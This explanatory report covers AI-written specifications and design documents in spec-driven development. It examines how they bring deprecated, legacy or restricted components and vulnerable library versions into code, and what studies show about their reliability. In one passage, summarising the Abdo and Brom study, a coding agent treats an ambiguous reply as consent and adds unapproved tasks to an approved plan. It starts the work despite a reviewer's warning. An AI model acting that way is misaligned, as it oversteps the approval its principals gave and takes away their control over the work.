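# The reliability of AI-written design documents and the reuse of outdated or disallowed software components

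## From design document to code when AI writes both

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project's files, edit them, run commands and propose changes with little human intervention. Many developers now have the agent draft a specification and a design document as well as code. The specification, or spec, sets out what the software must do and how to check that it does. The design document sets out how to build the software and which parts, interfaces, libraries and services to use. The same agent, or another one, then works from those documents. This is usually called spec-driven development.

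*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) traces the advice to write the specification first back five decades. It reports that the practice rarely lasted because specs took a lot of work to write, went stale as the system changed, and were hard to match to the code. Agents can now draft a spec in minutes, and the practice has spread to tens of thousands of public code repositories. But a design names dozens of things the software will rely on, and when an agent supplies those names, one of them can reach production without anyone having decided to use it.

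### Components, and what may be wrong with them

A component is any library, internal service, external service or API (the interface through which one program calls another) that a design relies on. A dependency is a component, usually a package of published code, that a project needs to build or run. Projects list their packages and versions in a manifest file, such as `package.json` in JavaScript. An internal service is not normally listed there, because the program reaches it over the network at an address written in the code or its settings.

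A new project may need to avoid deprecated, legacy, disallowed or restricted components. A deprecated component is still available, but its maintainers advise against using it and may remove it. A legacy component still runs inside an organisation that does not want new work to adopt it. The organisation's rules forbid a disallowed component for the use in question, whether or not it works. Policy, contract or law limits a restricted API to certain users or purposes.

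A component's age does not determine whether a company allows it. The legal department may reject the licence of a library released last month, so an agent that always picked the newest version of everything would still break rules. The company may also have reviewed a fifteen-year-old reporting tool and agreed to keep it.

In a hypothetical example, a company asks a coding agent to design a service for employees to claim back expenses. The agent's design relies on three components, among others.

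| Component | Its job in the design | Its standing | In the manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's retired sign-in service | Identifies the employee | Legacy: it still runs for older applications, and new ones should use its successor | No |
| Moment.js, a JavaScript date library | Reads and compares dates on receipts | Deprecated, and disallowed by the company | Yes |
| The salary API | Supplies the employee's pay grade, which sets the claim limit | Current and well maintained, but restricted to the payroll team | No |

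The company and its rules are fictional, but Moment.js is real. In September 2020 its maintainers declared it a legacy project in maintenance mode, said they would add no new features, and discouraged its use in new projects. That makes it deprecated in the terms used above. The company's ban is a separate fact that can't be learned by reading about Moment.js.

All three components work. The old sign-in service still responds to requests because other applications depend on it. Moment.js installs and handles dates correctly. The salary API in this story accepts calls from any program on the internal network, because the policy that reserves it for the payroll team is written in a document but not enforced by any technical control.

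### From prompt to pull request

Three tools set the usual sequence from design document to code. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, works with about thirty agents. GitHub summarises its core process as spec, plan, tasks, implement, with each phase producing a text file that feeds the next. Kiro, Amazon's coding environment with a built-in agent, uses three files named `requirements.md`, `design.md` and `tasks.md`. OpenSpec, an open-source tool from the company Fission AI, creates a folder for each proposed change and keeps the proposal, design and task list in it.

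The spec comes first. A person types a short description, and the agent expands it into a full document for the person to read and correct. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) advises users to focus on the "what" and "why" at this stage and leave out technical details. For the expenses service, the spec would state that an employee submits a receipt, a manager approves it, and claims above a limit need a second signature, none of which requires a salary API.

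In principle, then, no components have been chosen at this stage, but many specs already include some detail of how to build the software. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 specs from 266 active public repositories, and they estimate that 77.6% do. Three quarters of those name classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. Not all of these details identify a library, but a reader who waits for the design document before looking for components will sometimes look too late.

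Components properly enter at the plan, or design, stage. Spec Kit's users give the agent a technical direction, which it develops into a full plan. The sample instruction in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* names a framework, a database and a way of building the web pages in a couple of lines. A real service needs much more, and the agent fills in the rest. A copy of Spec Kit's plan template published by Mintlify, a documentation host, includes a "Primary Dependencies" field, which the agent has to complete even if the user had no preference. Kiro's agent also writes "technology stack recommendations" into `design.md` for the user to validate, according to Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*.

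How much users validate a design depends on the tool's approval step. Kiro normally waits for approval between phases, but a brief reply is enough. In Kiro's tutorial *Using specs for complex work*, a user who has read the design can type "LGTM" (looks good to me) and move on. In a faster mode, described in Kiro's *Quick Spec*, the agent asks its questions at the start and then writes all three files without stopping, so the user arrives at the task list after the design has been written. Amazon recommends the slower mode where compliance matters. Spec Kit users start every step by hand, while OpenSpec, according to the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, requires no approval. In the expenses case, someone who skims the design approves it because the sign-in service, date library and source for pay grades all look plausible.

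Kiro can also start with the design and then derive requirements that are feasible under it. A component chosen in the design can then shape what the software is supposed to do. For example, if the design already includes the salary API, a claim limit that varies by pay grade looks like a natural requirement.

Next the agent cuts the design into tasks: install Moment.js, connect the sign-in service, fetch the pay grade before checking a claim. Its main reader is the agent that will carry them out. Spec Kit has an optional command at this point that compares the spec, plan and task list and reports conflicts among them. It also has a "constitution", a file of project principles that governs the later steps. If the constitution rules out Moment.js, the comparison has something to catch. If it is silent, three files that all name Moment.js are consistent, and the command has no conflict to report.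 (How an organisation can write down what it allows, in such files or in a central list, is a subject of its own.)

Once the agent writes the code, the program depends on the components chosen in the design document. The agent adds Moment.js to the manifest, imports it wherever the code handles a date, and writes the addresses of the two internal services into the settings. This can happen quickly because, according to Kiro's *Specs*, the tool can work out which tasks depend on one another and run the independent ones in parallel, so several parts of the expenses service may start using the same library at once. Agents sometimes depart from the design while coding, but this is a weak safeguard because an agent that ignores instructions is as likely to drop a good choice as a bad one.

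The agent usually writes the tests too, either after the code or alongside it. Functional tests check behaviour, such as whether an employee can sign in, whether a receipt dated 31 January falls in the right month, and whether a claim over the limit goes to a second manager. The expenses service passes all of these tests. They don't check its components against the company's rules, because the spec they derive from covers claims and receipts but doesn't mention those rules. Agarwal and colleagues make the related point that when one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three.

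Spec Kit's last command, converge, checks the finished code against the spec, plan and tasks, and adds new tasks wherever it finds a gap. It therefore finds no gap in code that calls the salary API exactly as planned, but could well find one if an engineer replaced Moment.js by hand without updating the plan.

Finally, the agent or a developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the main code. This is the last point at which someone outside the conversation with the agent would ordinarily see the choice. By then the code usually exists. Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.2% of 5,979 pull requests that touched a spec file also changed code. Someone may have read some of those specs carefully earlier, outside GitHub's records. But a reviewer who first sees the design in such a pull request sees it alongside the finished code, so objecting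 to the salary API means asking for a rewrite.

### How long the document stays in force

After the merge, teams treat the spec in different ways. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguished three levels. A practice is *spec-first* if people write a spec for the task at hand and use it for that task. It is *spec-anchored* if they keep the spec afterwards and edit it as the feature changes. It is *spec-as-source* if they edit only the spec and a machine produces the code from it. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, uses the same terms and treats them as a scale, where each level gives the spec more authority over the code and requires more work from the team to keep the two aligned.

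The highest level is common in a few fields. Piskala notes that engineers at car makers build control algorithms as Simulink models and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. It was still experimental for general software when Böckeler tried Tessl, which put a do-not-edit notice at the top of its generated files. She ran it several times on the same spec and got different code.

The widely used tools sit lower, and some have no fixed position. Kiro keeps one living spec per feature. OpenSpec keeps a living spec for each capability of the system and an archive of every completed change. Böckeler judged Spec Kit to be spec-first in 2025, despite GitHub's talk of living documents, because it opened a new branch for each spec. In *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project*, GitHub has since left teams to decide whether finished specs should stand as historical records, serve as living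 contracts, or be updated with discoveries made while coding.

The choice determines where an unwanted component persists. If the expenses team works spec-first and discards the design, Moment.js stays in the code with no record of why, and a later engineer may take it for a deliberate choice. If the team keeps the design current, it can record the reason for a change there, but every agent that reads the design is told to use the retired sign-in service until someone corrects the page. Under spec-as-source, a fix made only in the code is lost at the next generation run, which restores whatever component the spec names. Correcting the design also leaves earlier change records unaltered in an archive like OpenSpec's, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents may come across outdated intent in such records.

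### Why the same correction costs more later

While the expenses service exists only as documents, correcting it takes little work. In Kiro, the agent regenerates only the task list when a task changes, and both the design and the task list when the design changes, according to Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*. It returns to the requirements only when the scope changes. Somebody who spots the salary API at this stage deletes a line and waits a few minutes.

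Once code exists, the work needed to replace a component depends on the component. Moment.js is the easiest of the three to replace, and an agent can do most of the work. But adding thirty days to a Moment.js date changes the date itself, whereas several of its successors return a new date and leave the original unchanged. A line-by-line swap can therefore leave a payment deadline thirty days early without causing an error. Tests may also need rewriting if the agent built them around Moment.js objects.

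The sign-in service is harder to replace because each claim in the database includes an employee number that the old service issued, and the new service issues different numbers. The team has to match every past claim to a new identity, including the claims of people who have left the company, while employees continue to submit receipts.

A code change cannot undo all the damage from using the salary API. The expenses service saved each employee's pay grade beside the claim so that auditors could see which limit applied. Copies are now in the database, its backups and a monthly report that the finance team depends on. Removing the API call prevents new copies, but someone must still trace the old ones, find out who could read them, and persuade the payroll team to offer another way to set a limit.

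Agents make rewriting code so easy that the early mistake over the date library matters little. The other two mistakes are harder to fix, because most of what has to change is stored data and other people's work, which an agent can't simply regenerate. They may also be discovered late. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) recalls Winston Royce's 1970 complaint that developers first experienced their requirements, rather than analysing them, during testing, so gaps came to light late. The paper adds that automation makes implementation much less expensive but is reducing engineers' view of the code. Testing did expose the mistakes Royce described, but the expenses service passes its tests, so the company may learn of the problem only when it switches off the old sign-in service, or when someone on the payroll team notices an unfamiliar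 caller in the logs.

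## How reliable AI-written specifications are

The design document for the expenses service contained a mistake that each later step built on. How often this happens depends on how reliable agent-written documents are. A team can trust a document only if it passes four tests, and it can pass three and still fail the other.

| Test | What a reliable document does | How the expenses design could fail |
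|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Matches what the requester wants | It sets claim limits by pay grade, which nobody asked for |
| Completeness | Covers every behaviour and constraint that matters | It never mentions who may open another employee's receipts |
| Factual correctness | Describes systems and libraries as they are | It assumes that adding days to a Moment.js date leaves the original unchanged |
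| Agreement with current rules | Uses only what the organisation allows today | It relies on the retired sign-in service |

Only the requester can judge fidelity, meaning whether a specification is faithful to what they wanted. Readers can check a factual claim against documentation or a running system, but neither shows whether the company allows a component. Researchers have begun to measure fidelity and completeness, but they have barely measured factual correctness and appear to have published no measurements of agreement with current rules.

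### Fidelity and completeness

An agent that receives a vague request often fills the gaps itself. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who said the agent was "making a decision even if I don't". A guess also gains authority once it is written into a spec. A blog post from the company WiLine describes an agent that derived a five-minute budget from a project principle and recorded it as a success criterion. This guess remained in place until a person challenged it.

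*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) comes closest to directly evaluating model-written specs. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work that they had run themselves with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent wrote a decision record, a spec, a plan and a task list, and a second agent checked each document for a fixed list of defects. Review reports survive for four of the specs, and in each case the first review found at least one defect that the writing agent had to fix before handing the document over. Across all the reviews of those four specs, the reviewer reported eight times that a spec failed to cover something in the decision record, and six times that a spec contained a decision that was not in the record.

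Nobody checked these findings against an independent answer, so some may be false alarms. The reviewer returned a clean report in only 5 of 111 calls, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual result. Either the documents were poor or the reviewer reported too many faults, and the data cannot show which. Some of the work was also books and research papers rather than specifications. The study therefore shows that these faults occur, but does not give a reliable rate.

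One lapse is better established because the authors objected to it. During work on a book, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took the authors' ambiguous reply as consent to replace them, and added four tasks to a task list they had already approved. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and started the work within two minutes. It treated the authors' approval of the earlier version as covering the new one. The authors later ordered it to put the old figures back.

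The most careful measurement comes from a Google study, *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), which used 90 bugs that the company's engineers had already fixed. An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, read the corrected source file and wrote a spec of what must hold before and after each function runs. A larger model then judged whether the spec included the rule that the bug had broken. The spec included that rule in 61.1% of single attempts, and in at least one of five attempts for 78.9% of the bugs.

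Many of the gaps would be easy to overlook. The researchers classified 141 runs in which the spec lacked the rule and the resulting tests missed the bug. In 35 of them the spec left out a whole method, in 32 it covered normal operation but not errors, and in 25 it mentioned a constant or a format without giving the exact value. For example, a spec for the expenses service might mention a claim limit but omit the amount, and it would look finished to someone skimming it.

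These percentages do not apply directly to design documents. The agent could read correct code, whereas an agent designing new software starts from a short request, which probably makes omissions more likely. A stronger model might omit less. The test also checked for only one rule per bug, so a spec that passed could still have had other gaps.

*Putting models to the secure coding test* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes a smaller test that did start from a request. An engineer gave Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5 the same prompt, which described a portal where people log in, upload files, search documents and comment on them. Each model built the portal once in its default mode and once in plan mode, where the agent proposes a plan for approval before it writes code. All six portals let any logged-in user open other users' documents.

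The engineer acknowledged afterwards that the prompt had never said documents were private. It could even be read as describing a portal where everyone can read everything. But the questions in the planning sessions covered frameworks and database tools, not who should be able to see a document. The user approved plans in which this had been decided but not stated. Someone who wanted private documents would have had to notice that an otherwise thorough plan didn't mention who could see them.

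### Facts and current rules

To enforce factual correctness, Abdo and Brom's workflow requires each spec to include a table in which the agent confirms every technical claim in a source it has opened. The most common blocking finding in the study, cited 15 times, was a technical claim missing from that table. An unproved claim may still be true, so this figure is not an error rate, but it shows that explicitly instructing the agent to verify claims did not ensure that it did so.

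No study seems to have measured reliability directly by checking each statement about a library or service in a large set of designs against the real thing. SpecMine, a public collection of specs released by Agarwal and colleagues, contains data that could support part of such a study. For 435,401 references from task lists to code, it records whether the named file existed when the author committed the list. The researchers leave it to others to work out how often the files were missing and why. A missing file is not necessarily an error, because a task may name a file that it will create. The most studied factual error is the naming of outdated libraries and versions, which has its own literature.

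Quality scores for specs do not fill this gap. Claudino and colleagues used evidence from the documents of 114 open-source repositories to score each repository from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, most of them from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements. Two raters agreed exactly on 80% of the ratings in a first trial round and 83% in a second, so they could apply the scale fairly consistently. But the qualities include whether a document is unambiguous, consistent and verifiable, and an instruction to use the retired sign-in service could score well on all three.

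There is even less evidence on whether AI-written specifications follow an organisation's current rules. Abdo and Brom's reviewer compared documents with a "project memory" file, and only one blocking finding cited a conflict with it. But the file held lessons from earlier work, such as a known pitfall with a file-syncing program, not company policy. A proper test would give an agent a realistic set of policies, some of them recently changed, and count the violations in its designs.

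A rules file can also be out of date. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in projects where an instruction file no longer matched the code. When nobody added a correction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. If a rules file still lists the old sign-in service, an agent will probably keep choosing it.

### How people write, keep and read specs

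The largest study of the practice shows how much in specs could be wrong and how much scrutiny they get, though it does not score them as right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories; 99.7% of the files were first committed in 2025 or later. Many of these repositories hold homework or abandoned experiments, so the researchers drew a sample of 266 that had at least ten stars, an open-source licence, a recognised spec tool and ten or more commits to their specs. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec tools, and analysed 99 relevant posts and comments from Reddit. Nearly all the interviewees had agents draft their specs, then read and corrected the drafts.

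Of the specs studied, 77.6% contain some implementation detail, and each detail can be wrong or go out of date. In 58.2% of specs, such detail takes up a section or more. Interviewees included it despite the tools' advice, often because the agent could not have known about an internal API or a team's conventions. The researchers point out that class names and library versions change while the intended behaviour stays the same, so a more detailed spec goes out of date sooner. They did not count library versions separately, so the share of specs that specify a particular version is unknown.

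The study also found that 81.5% of spec files have a single recorded commit, but this is weak evidence that people write specs once and never correct them. The recorded histories do not follow a file when it moves, and OpenSpec, which produced 78.4% of the sample's files, moves every finished change into an archive. Of its archived records, 95.4% have one commit, compared with 47.4% of its living specs. People may also revise a draft several times before they commit it. To measure whether specs go out of date, researchers would have to find cases where the software's behaviour changed and the spec did not.

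Public review of specs is sparse. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments found on particular lines of specs. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies in threads that a bot or another person had started. Only 112 human comments started a discussion, and they came from 31 repositories. In 210 of the 266 repositories, nobody had left a line comment on a spec.

Some review may happen outside GitHub, but the interviews, like the comments, suggest that review is often incomplete. Most practitioners who used spec tools, rather than building them, read specs only in part or handed the review to another agent. Those who read every line usually worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specs together. There is therefore a fair chance that nobody has read the part of a design that names a wrong component, even when somebody has formally approved the document.

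Most interviewees nevertheless said specs had made their agents more reliable. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from the specs, because the models were improving over the same months. One concluded that "this has largely to do with models becoming so much better". Others preferred direct prompting. A team on Reddit that had used specs for months said they "couldn't prove it improved the code", and reported using two to three times as many tokens and taking about twice as long.

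In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) argues the opposite, that the limit on dependability is discipline in writing specs rather than the capability of models. Farrag draws on 67 sources on AI-assisted programming and a four-month pilot with three teams. Farrag presents the pilot as illustrative, and like the interviews, it cannot separate the two causes. Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that might separate them. Agents using several versions of a model would attempt the same tasks, some with a spec, some without one, and some working for a developer who had written a spec but withheld it. The third group would help test whether writing a spec helps mainly by making the developer think.

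### Whether specs improve the code

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so the evidence for specs comes from less direct comparisons. Claudino and colleagues ranked repositories by the scores of their specs and found that bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 in the bottom third, and larger teams may have fewer fixes for other reasons, such as more testing. Results for the density of bugs and vulnerabilities were mixed. The researchers treat the association as a hypothesis to test, and it does not show that a better spec would have prevented any particular bug.

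Hill's working paper *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* (2026) uses a much larger sample of 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request's description. A bug report that a person wrote in a few minutes could supply one of those signs, so Hill's comparison is about written planning in general and can't isolate the effect of a spec that an agent drafted.

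The Google experiment has a proper comparison group, though it tested how well agents write tests, not software. One agent wrote a spec of the existing code and then wrote tests from that spec. Another, with the same model and tools, wrote tests directly. Both worked from the corrected code, with the old tests removed. The researchers then ran each set of tests on the earlier, faulty version and counted the bug as found if a test failed.

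With one attempt per bug, the agent that wrote a spec found 41.1% of the bugs and the agent that didn't found 36.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Over five attempts, the figures rose to 63.2% and 53.4%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.035). The spec increased token use by 38%. Tests found the bug in 54.9% of runs where the spec included the rule the bug broke, and in 19.4% of runs where it didn't. Part of this gap may come from differences between the bugs, since a rule that is easy to spot in the code is probably also easy to test.

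This experiment is the best evidence that writing a spec can improve an agent's later work. Its main limitation is that the spec described code people had already corrected. In ordinary use the code may still contain the bug, and an agent writing a spec from it could record the faulty behaviour as intended. The agent also reads comments, documentation and calls from other parts of the program to work out what the developers meant. This should help, but the experiment did not measure how well it works when the code is wrong.

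Datadog's comparison of plan and default modes is closer to everyday use and much smaller. Planning changed which flaws each model introduced, without making the code consistently safer. Sonnet 5 added more defences in plan mode, but its download button did not work. GPT 5.5 stopped leaking password-reset codes, but people who registered at the same moment could gain administrator rights. Composer 2.5 got worse, because its planned version fell back on a fixed secret key if the operator forgot to set one, and an attacker who knew that key could pose as an administrator.

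Planning did not stop models from choosing deprecated components either. Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5 tried to install the same deprecated release of multer, a file-upload library, in both modes, and a filter on the engineer's machine blocked it. The engineer found "no meaningful correlation" between plan mode and security. This is a reason to doubt that a plan makes code safe by default, but with one run for each combination of model and mode, the test could not have detected a moderate benefit. Datadog sells security software, including the scanner used in the test, and many findings came from a review by Sonnet 5, one of the models under test.

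Piskala makes a much stronger claim, that controlled studies show "error reductions of up to 50%" when people refine the specs. Piskala cites an article by Griffin and Carroll on the technology news site InfoQ and one by Naszcyniec on Red Hat's site for developers, but does not name a controlled study, a model, a task or a kind of error. EY's *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* also gives a figure of "up to 50%", but for savings in delivery time, and gives 40% for defects. Because Piskala's claim, as cited, has no identifiable experiment behind it, it should not count as evidence alongside Google's 9.8-point gain.

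### How one error reaches the code and the tests

Teams that rely on agents mostly check the code with tests, and nearly all of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees had agents write those too. Suppose company policy requires a second signature on expense claims above 500, but the design for the expenses service sets the limit at 5,000. The agent codes a limit of 5,000, then uses the same design to write a test that a claim for 4,900 needs no second signature. The test passes. A test written from a correct design would have passed too, so the result shows that the code matches the design but not whether the limit is right.

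*The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) describes the same process for ambiguous requirements. An agent settles on one interpretation and quickly repeats it in the code, tests and documentation. The paper reports no experiment, but its reasoning is sound. Agreement among the code, tests and documentation offers little reassurance if two of them are copied from the third.

Some errors are still found because they make a program crash. In the Google experiment, 34 runs found the bug even though the spec had missed the relevant rule. The researchers attributed this to luck, since broad tests or simple crash checks happened to trigger the fault. A wrong limit or a retired service doesn't cause a crash, so a crash check would miss it.

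Tests can expose a faulty spec if they do not simply repeat it. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) gives a small example from whenwords, a project made up of a written spec and tests, with no code. The spec required rounding up in several situations, but three of the tests required rounding down. A contributor noticed the conflict, which showed the maintainer that a decision was needed, though not which version was right. If an agent had generated all the tests from the spec, they would probably have required rounding up too, and there would have been no conflict.

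An error in an AI-written design document can pass several checks. In *The Design Doc Was Wrong. AI Trusted It Anyway*, the developer Zhu describes a side project for which Claude wrote the design document. One section calculated a value by multiplying two stored fields. To keep two decimal places, the software stored each field as 100 times its real value, and the design divided the product by 10,000 to compensate. Zhu read the design and found it reasonable. DeepSeek, a model from a different company, wrote the code from the formula. A review agent confirmed that the code matched the design, and Zhu approved both. Zhu discovered the error in the simulator, which showed 120,000 instead of 1,200.

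Using models from two companies gave no protection because both relied on the same page. DeepSeek implemented the formula as written, and the review agent correctly reported that the code matched it. Nobody checked whether the formula calculated the intended quantity.

Zhu changed the divisor to 1,000,000 and reports that this fixed the problem, but the published explanation is inconsistent. If each field is 100 times too large, their product is 100 × 100 = 10,000 times too large, so the correct divisor is 10,000. Zhu also offers a check using real stored values of 10,000 and 1,200. Their product is 12,000,000, and dividing by 10,000 gives 1,200. Zhu rejects this result, saying the answer should be 12. Under the storage rule, however, those fields stand for 100 and 12, so 1,200 is correct.

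The extra factor of 100 must have come from somewhere else. One of the fields may have been a percentage, although Zhu does not mention this possibility. To calculate 12% of 10,000, the software would store the amount as 1,000,000 and the percentage as 1,200, and their product is 1,200,000,000. Dividing that by 10,000 gives 120,000, the figure in the simulator, while dividing it by 1,000,000 gives the 1,200 that Zhu expected. If so, the design handled the decimal places correctly but left out the division by 100 that a percentage requires.

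Zhu now treats every formula in a design as unverified until someone has worked it out by hand with concrete numbers. This is sensible, but the faulty check in Zhu's post shows that it depends on knowing the right answer independently. Zhu caught the original error by knowing what the simulator should display, which neither the design nor the two agents had supplied.

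## Why models name outdated libraries and versions

A design that names Moment.js contains no obvious mistake, because the library still works. Other designs name a release with a known security flaw, or a package that nobody has published. These faults have different effects when someone tries to build the software.

| Fault | Example | What normally happens |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated call | Passing `bw` to the violin-plot function of seaborn 0.13.0, a Python charting library that now expects `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` | It works, often with a warning, until the maintainers remove it |
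| Old version | NumPy 1.24.3, a 2023 release of a numerical library | It installs if the rest of the project is old enough to match |
| Vulnerable version | Version 41.0.3 of cryptography, a Python encryption library | It installs and works, with no visible sign of the flaw |
| Invented version | Version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, an image library whose real releases have longer numbers, such as 4.8.0.74 | Installation fails |
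| Invented package | `@ember/service`, which is part of the web framework Ember and not a package of its own | Installation fails, unless somebody has registered the name |

A version's age does not by itself determine whether it is vulnerable. Researchers usually count a version as vulnerable if it has at least one CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

### How old code becomes the default

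A language model learns to write code by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of programs, tutorials, forum answers and documentation. Examples of old interfaces have accumulated in that collection for years. Moment.js came out in 2011 and its maintainers did not discourage new use until 2020, so tutorials and projects from those nine years use it without any warning. Those examples weaken the effect of later pages that advise against it.

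Projects also keep old versions long after newer ones appear. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a substantial share of about 70,000 Python manifests from public repositories named versions from the first half of a library's release history. When such files are in a model's training data, the old version numbers appear there many times.

Training mixes code from different periods. The code rarely indicates which library version its author used, and the model stores what it learns in a single set of weights, with no separate record for each version. The training data also stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date of its newest material. Releases from the month before the cutoff have had little time to appear in other people's code, and later releases are absent. A model may therefore write an old version even when its training data includes a newer one, because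 the old one appears more often in similar code.

Cipollone and colleagues tested how well 13 models distinguish between versions of a library. They wrote roughly 124,000 questions on 29 versions of three scientific Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Each question asked for a missing function call in real code, the name of a function that matched a description, or a function's full list of parameters. The researchers then compared the models' results on functions that stayed the same in every version with their results on functions that were changed, added or removed.

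GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, averaged 92.3 out of 100 on the unchanged functions and 86.1 on the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. For most models, the gap widened with newer releases of a library, while scores on unchanged functions stayed nearly flat. New functions tend to be more specialised than a library's original ones, which may explain part of the gap.

Describing the needed function in the prompt raised scores on the missing-call questions by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number changed some of the models' answers but brought no further gain. A design document that specifies PyTorch 2.4 may therefore do little by itself to make an agent write code that suits that version.

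A later training cutoff would not solve the whole problem, since closeness to the cutoff did not explain the decline on newer releases. Model size did not explain it either. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored higher overall, but their scores fell about as steeply from old releases to new ones as those of smaller versions. When three models reasoned at length before answering the PyTorch questions, their scores rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate.

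When the models chose a wrong function, it was usually one that existed in the right version of the library, and hardly ever one that existed only in another version. They tended to fall back on common functions that work in most versions. Confusion between versions was clearer when the models had to list a function's parameters from memory, where generally between 6% and 14% of their answers belonged to a different version.

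### Which versions models choose

Cipollone and colleagues told the models which version to use, whereas *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which versions models choose on their own. Its test, PinTrace, consists of 1,000 Python questions posted on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The questions involve 267 libraries, which the researchers balanced so that a few popular ones would not dominate.

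GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven open-weight models each answered every question twice. The researchers prompted them once to give each library's version in a comment beside its import, and once to list the versions in a separate `requirements.txt` file, the usual Python manifest. They then looked up the results in February 2026 copies of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities.

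How often a model gave version numbers depended heavily on the format of the answer. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95.18% of the libraries it mentioned when it wrote comments, but for only 6.45% when it wrote a manifest. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% for comments and from 6.45% to 59.19% for manifests. If a manifest has no version for a library, the installer normally takes the newest release that fits, so the same model can bring in an old library or a current one depending on the format. A design template with a space for version numbers would probably produce results closer to those for comments, though Wang and colleagues did not test one.

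In the comments, the models mostly named the same versions. For requests, a library that fetches web pages and has more than 50 releases, 75% of the comments gave version 2.31.0. For Django REST framework, 73% gave 3.14.0.

These were mostly old releases. The median version a model named came out between 9 and 31 months before that model's knowledge cutoff. Both ends of that range are uncertain, because the researchers learned the cutoffs of Kimi K2.5 (9 months) and Qwen3.5-397B (31 months) by asking the models, which often give the wrong date. The figure for GPT-5.4, about 16 months, is more reliable because its cutoff of August 2025 is published.

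The release dates may be more informative than the lags. Kimi's median version dates from July 2023 and Qwen3.5's from June 2023, although the models' supposed cutoffs are 21 months apart. One would expect this if models repeat the versions most common in their training text, even when they have seen newer ones. The questions may also have led the models to name older versions, since three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022 and some describe the software of that time.

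Many of the old versions had known vulnerabilities. When models gave versions in comments, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks, depending on the model, included at least one library version with a CVE. When they gave versions in manifests, the range was 21.80% to 44.30%. Of the vulnerable versions in comments, 62.75% to 74.51% were rated high or critical in severity.

Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one CVE on record, so these rates are higher than they would be for Python code in general. A CVE also applies to a version of a library, and a program may never use the faulty part.

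When a model named a library without a version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1 tops their list of vulnerable choices, with 400 appearances across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the researchers found that GPT-5.4 never named a version newer than its cutoff. The same assumption largely determines the manifest results. GPT-5.4 left out the version for more than 93% of libraries, yet 28.10% of its tasks still counted as vulnerable, apparently mostly because of versions the researchers had assumed.

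Depending on the model, 72.27% to 91.37% of the CVEs were already public before the training cutoff, so fresher training data alone would not have prevented the exposure. An advisory typically appears on a few pages, while the affected version number appears in thousands of manifests that do not mention the advisory. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to connect a version with its security record when they specify it. OpenAI support told them that "there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions".

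Old versions often failed to install as well. On Python 3.12, the libraries installed and the code then passed an automatic check for mismatched code in between 19.70% and 63.20% of the tasks with versions in comments. One common cause of failure was that Python 3.12 dropped `distutils`, a module that many older packages need to install. On a second set of tasks, the code from DeepSeek-V3.2 passed these checks 90.77% of the time on Python 3.10 and 34.19% of the time on Python 3.12. Developers can see when an installation fails, but they can install a vulnerable version without seeing any error.

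### One version and its advisories

Wang and colleagues give a real example. They prompted a model with a task from BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises, that called for the cryptography library. The model wrote plausible, working code and put the comment `VERSION=41.0.3` beside the import. In a manifest, that becomes `cryptography==41.0.3`, where the double equals sign restricts the installer to that release. PyPI still supplies the release and the installation succeeds, although the researchers' database lists seven CVEs for it.

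According to CVE-2023-49083, one advisory that covers this version, loading PKCS#7 certificates can crash the program, so an attacker who can submit such a file may be able to take a service down. The maintainers fixed the fault in version 41.0.6.

Version 41.0.3 came out in August 2023, and the advisory followed in November. Anyone who wrote `cryptography==41.0.3` in a manifest that August was choosing the latest release. The line reads the same today, and training on it alone gives a model no information about the later advisory.

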